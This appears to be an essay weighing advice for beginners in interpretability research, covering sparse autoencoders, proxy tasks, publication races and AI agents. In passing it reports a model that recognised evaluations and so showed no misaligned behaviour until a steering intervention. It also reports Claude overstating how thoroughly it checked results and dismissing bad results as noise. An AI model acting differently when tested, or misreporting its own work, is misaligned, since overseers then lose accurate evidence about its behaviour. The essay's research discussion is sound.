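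### Small papers may not add up

Interpretability has already had a wave of small papers that added up to less than people hoped. They were about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for splitting a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. Researchers train a second network to rewrite each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

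Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and almost all the weights f are zero. Researchers hoped each direction would correspond to one concept. They scored an SAE by how few directions it used and how closely the sum matched x, so anyone who improved that trade-off had a clear claim, a baseline and a main experiment.

This is very close to the kind of project Nanda recommends for a first paper, one with an obvious story. Yet in his guide for beginners he calls incremental SAE research a fad, including papers he worked on. He thinks such papers made sense while each one taught the field something, but that this is no longer true.

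In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda's team says it made significant tactical errors by measuring progress by this score for much of 2024. A perfect match would have been wonderful, but the team couldn't say what a slightly smaller error allowed anyone to do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

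The team learned more when it tested SAEs on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, tried to use them to detect harmful requests, some disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks the detectors hadn't seen. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, was nearly perfect. A detector using a single SAE direction couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 directions could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

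Other tests were also discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which Nanda also co-authored, found that simple methods could match SAEs on tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as spotting bad data. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that they wanted SAEs to win, and that early successes kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, and found that they recovered 9% of those features.

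The best reply to the objection is that small projects also helped end the wave. Smith and colleagues published their results as informal "snippets" because they didn't think the material suited a paper. The mistake in 2024 was the choice of measure, and a two-year project to improve the same score would have been worse.

Nanda thinks sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what they're looking for. They perform worse than simpler tools when researchers already have a concept in mind.

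His team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal the team can't test yet. Success on a good proxy task would convince you that you were closer to the goal. The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 suddenly had a failure rate of 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the failure rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so a very small method can produce a useful result.

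*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes practical tasks, arguing that if interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. The criticism is aimed at the DeepMind team's new direction, not at short projects, but it's a fair warning to beginners who pick a task because it produces a score. The team answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to find a goal that someone else has hidden in a model.

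Nanda tells people to start worrying about fads only when they move from mini-projects to sprints, so training yet another SAE variant could be a reasonable exercise but a poor subject for a paper.

### Important work may need patience

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues against rewarding quick results. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, imagines two newcomers who join MATS or a similar programme. Alice spends months working on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem and gets results, so funders keep paying him. When this happens across a field, the field fills with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

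Wentworth doesn't mention Nanda, and wrote his post about eight months before the guide for beginners appeared. But a rule to consider another project after two days without learning anything new would push Alice out even faster. One reader replied in a review of the post that much of what Wentworth dismisses is sensible prioritisation of problems people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows.

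Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, raised a related worry in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and thinks that demanding this of researchers steers them away from deep discoveries. That part of his comment is about the DeepMind team's reasoning, though he says most of the rest is about other parts of the field. Neither he nor Wentworth was discussing how to train beginners.

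The best-known evidence that patience helps research comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes. HHMI funds people for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review, and winds down its support gradually if it doesn't renew. The prize winners mostly relied on shorter government grants for specific projects. Azoulay and his colleagues weighted the prize winners to resemble the HHMI scientists before their appointments.

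HHMI funding led scientists to publish an estimated 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. It also led to an estimated 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work. You would expect more hits and more flops if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

The HHMI study is good evidence for giving proven scientists more time, but weak evidence for giving it to beginners. HHMI's appointees already ran laboratories and had years of practice at choosing problems. They also received generous funding and unusual freedom, so the study can't separate the effect of the longer horizon from the effects of these other benefits. HHMI also gave them permission to fail early on, which beginners already have in a mini-project that nobody else needs to see. The finding is more of a problem for Nanda's MATS stream, where continuing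 depends largely on a two-week sprint.

The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to do it, though its members disagree about how much. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. They describe their own two-week limit as a time to make a conscious decision, and say people can keep the problem and change the approach. As an invented example, suppose each approach to a hard problem has a 10% chance of showing promise within two weeks. One two-week sprint will probably fail, but five sprints on different approaches have a 41% chance that at least one shows promise, a benefit that a beginner misses by changing problems every time.

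The DeepMind team also relaxes its rules for people with more experience. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic follows its curiosity and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, and the DeepMind team thinks the group's success justifies this. For people earlier in their careers, the DeepMind team often recommends choosing a tentative proxy task, exploring for a few days and then reconsidering the task. This seems to protect curiosity better than a six-month project does, since a beginner can follow a surprise without committing half a year to it.

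### Racing to publish can lower quality

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied what happens when scientists fear that someone else will publish first. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, which includes objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. They estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. Structures that looked more important attracted more competitors, and researchers finished them faster and to a lower standard.

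Important structures might be harder to solve well. To check, Hill and Stein looked at research consortia whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. The pattern was much weaker there, which supports their view that racing causes much of the damage.

Small papers in interpretability are probably more likely to be scooped than long ones. If one person can finish a project in two weeks, so can many others. The DeepMind team also encourages researchers to look for new phenomena in the latest models and be the first to investigate them properly. This helps researchers find easy discoveries, but it can also put them in competition with others studying the same phenomenon. A MATS fellow from early 2026 reported avoiding two dead ends only because other fellows happened to know that someone was already working on the same ideas. People outside such a network will often find out only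 when the other paper appears.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes another pressure besides racing, one that discourages rigorous work. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, wants the field to test its explanations much more strictly. But a researcher who adopts a stricter test may do a lot of extra work for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one, so nobody wants to write that paper. Gao is criticizing the field's incentives, and Nanda commented on a draft of the piece.

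Beginners may also take publication more personally. In *Throwback Thursday* (Raffel, 2026), the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel says he learned years ago not to treat a rejection as a judgment of himself or even of the paper, but that his junior co-authors hadn't. He wrote this in 2021 about the field in general.

Nanda already addresses this objection in his advice, where he warns against choosing questions to please a conference and lets beginners keep their mini-projects private. Beginners who replicate a published paper also aren't racing to publish first. However, his mentoring programme advertises that the typical fellow publishes at least one paper at a top conference as joint first author, and applicants will reasonably conclude that he expects the same of them. The objection therefore applies more strongly to people trying to get into a programme or finish a paper there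 than to people in their first month of practice.

### AI agents can do much of a mini-project

A mini-project of one to five days is about 8 to 40 hours of work, and AI agents can now complete many tasks of that length. METR (November 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. That limit was about an hour in March 2025, and METR now finds it doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 40 hours about two months after the report. Beginners take longer than skilled people, so agents may already be able to complete a beginner's five-day project.

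METR's new tasks have answers that a program can check, but everyday research often doesn't. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. That is similar to the success rate on METR's tasks, which are roughly ten times as long, but OpenAI's rate had doubled in seven months.

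AI agents are weakest at what Nanda calls research taste. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

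Coding agents make small projects faster to finish, but they also make it easier for beginners to learn little from them. A beginner could ask an agent to replicate the refusal paper and have plots within hours, without learning how the experiment works or how it could go wrong. Nanda was already warning about this in 2025, when he told people to use AI tools for most research code but not to copy and paste code while working through tutorials, because finishing the exercise isn't the point.

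Faster experiments also don't help much if the researcher can't judge the results. Take the earlier example in which one idea in five is good, and suppose agents let someone try up to ten ideas instead of three, with enough time left to finish one. With perfect judgement, the chance of committing to a good idea rises from 49% to 89%. But if a quarter of the bad ideas also look good, it rises only from 39% to about 50%. More attempts can't raise it above 50%, because the researcher is as likely to stop at a bad idea as at a good one.

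The MATS fellow from early 2026 ran into this problem with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When asked to set up a blind review of some data, Claude chose a file name that included the behaviour reviewers were meant to guess. It also tended to dismiss bad results as noise and to claim it had checked thoroughly after reading a small sample. The fellow could supervise two experiments at once, but when there were four, all of them had serious logical flaws. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a beginner still has to notice the ones that remain.

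Mentors seem to be responding by asking for more. The fellow's mentors kept pushing for faster and more ambitious work, and MATS raised its weekly computing budget from $1,000 to $2,000 per fellow for the following cohort to encourage larger projects. Nanda's guide predates the latest agents, and he said at the time that he expected its advice on AI tools to become outdated quickly.

Small projects have probably lost more value as credentials than as training. Nanda argues for public work because employers need evidence that is hard to fake, but a competent replication is now fairly easy to produce with an AI agent. His own application process already took this into account in 2025. He strongly encouraged applicants to use AI because he wanted to see how well they would do research with the tools they would really have. He also said his ideal application would teach him something new, and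 a routine replication rarely does that, even if the code is clean.

Interviewers can still distinguish applicants by why they chose a question, which result they distrusted and what they did about it. Nanda suggests writing down why an experiment seems worth running, then checking later whether that reasoning was right. He meant this as practice in setting priorities, but a dated log of such decisions would also give an interviewer something to ask about. Applicants who let an agent make the decisions would have trouble explaining them.
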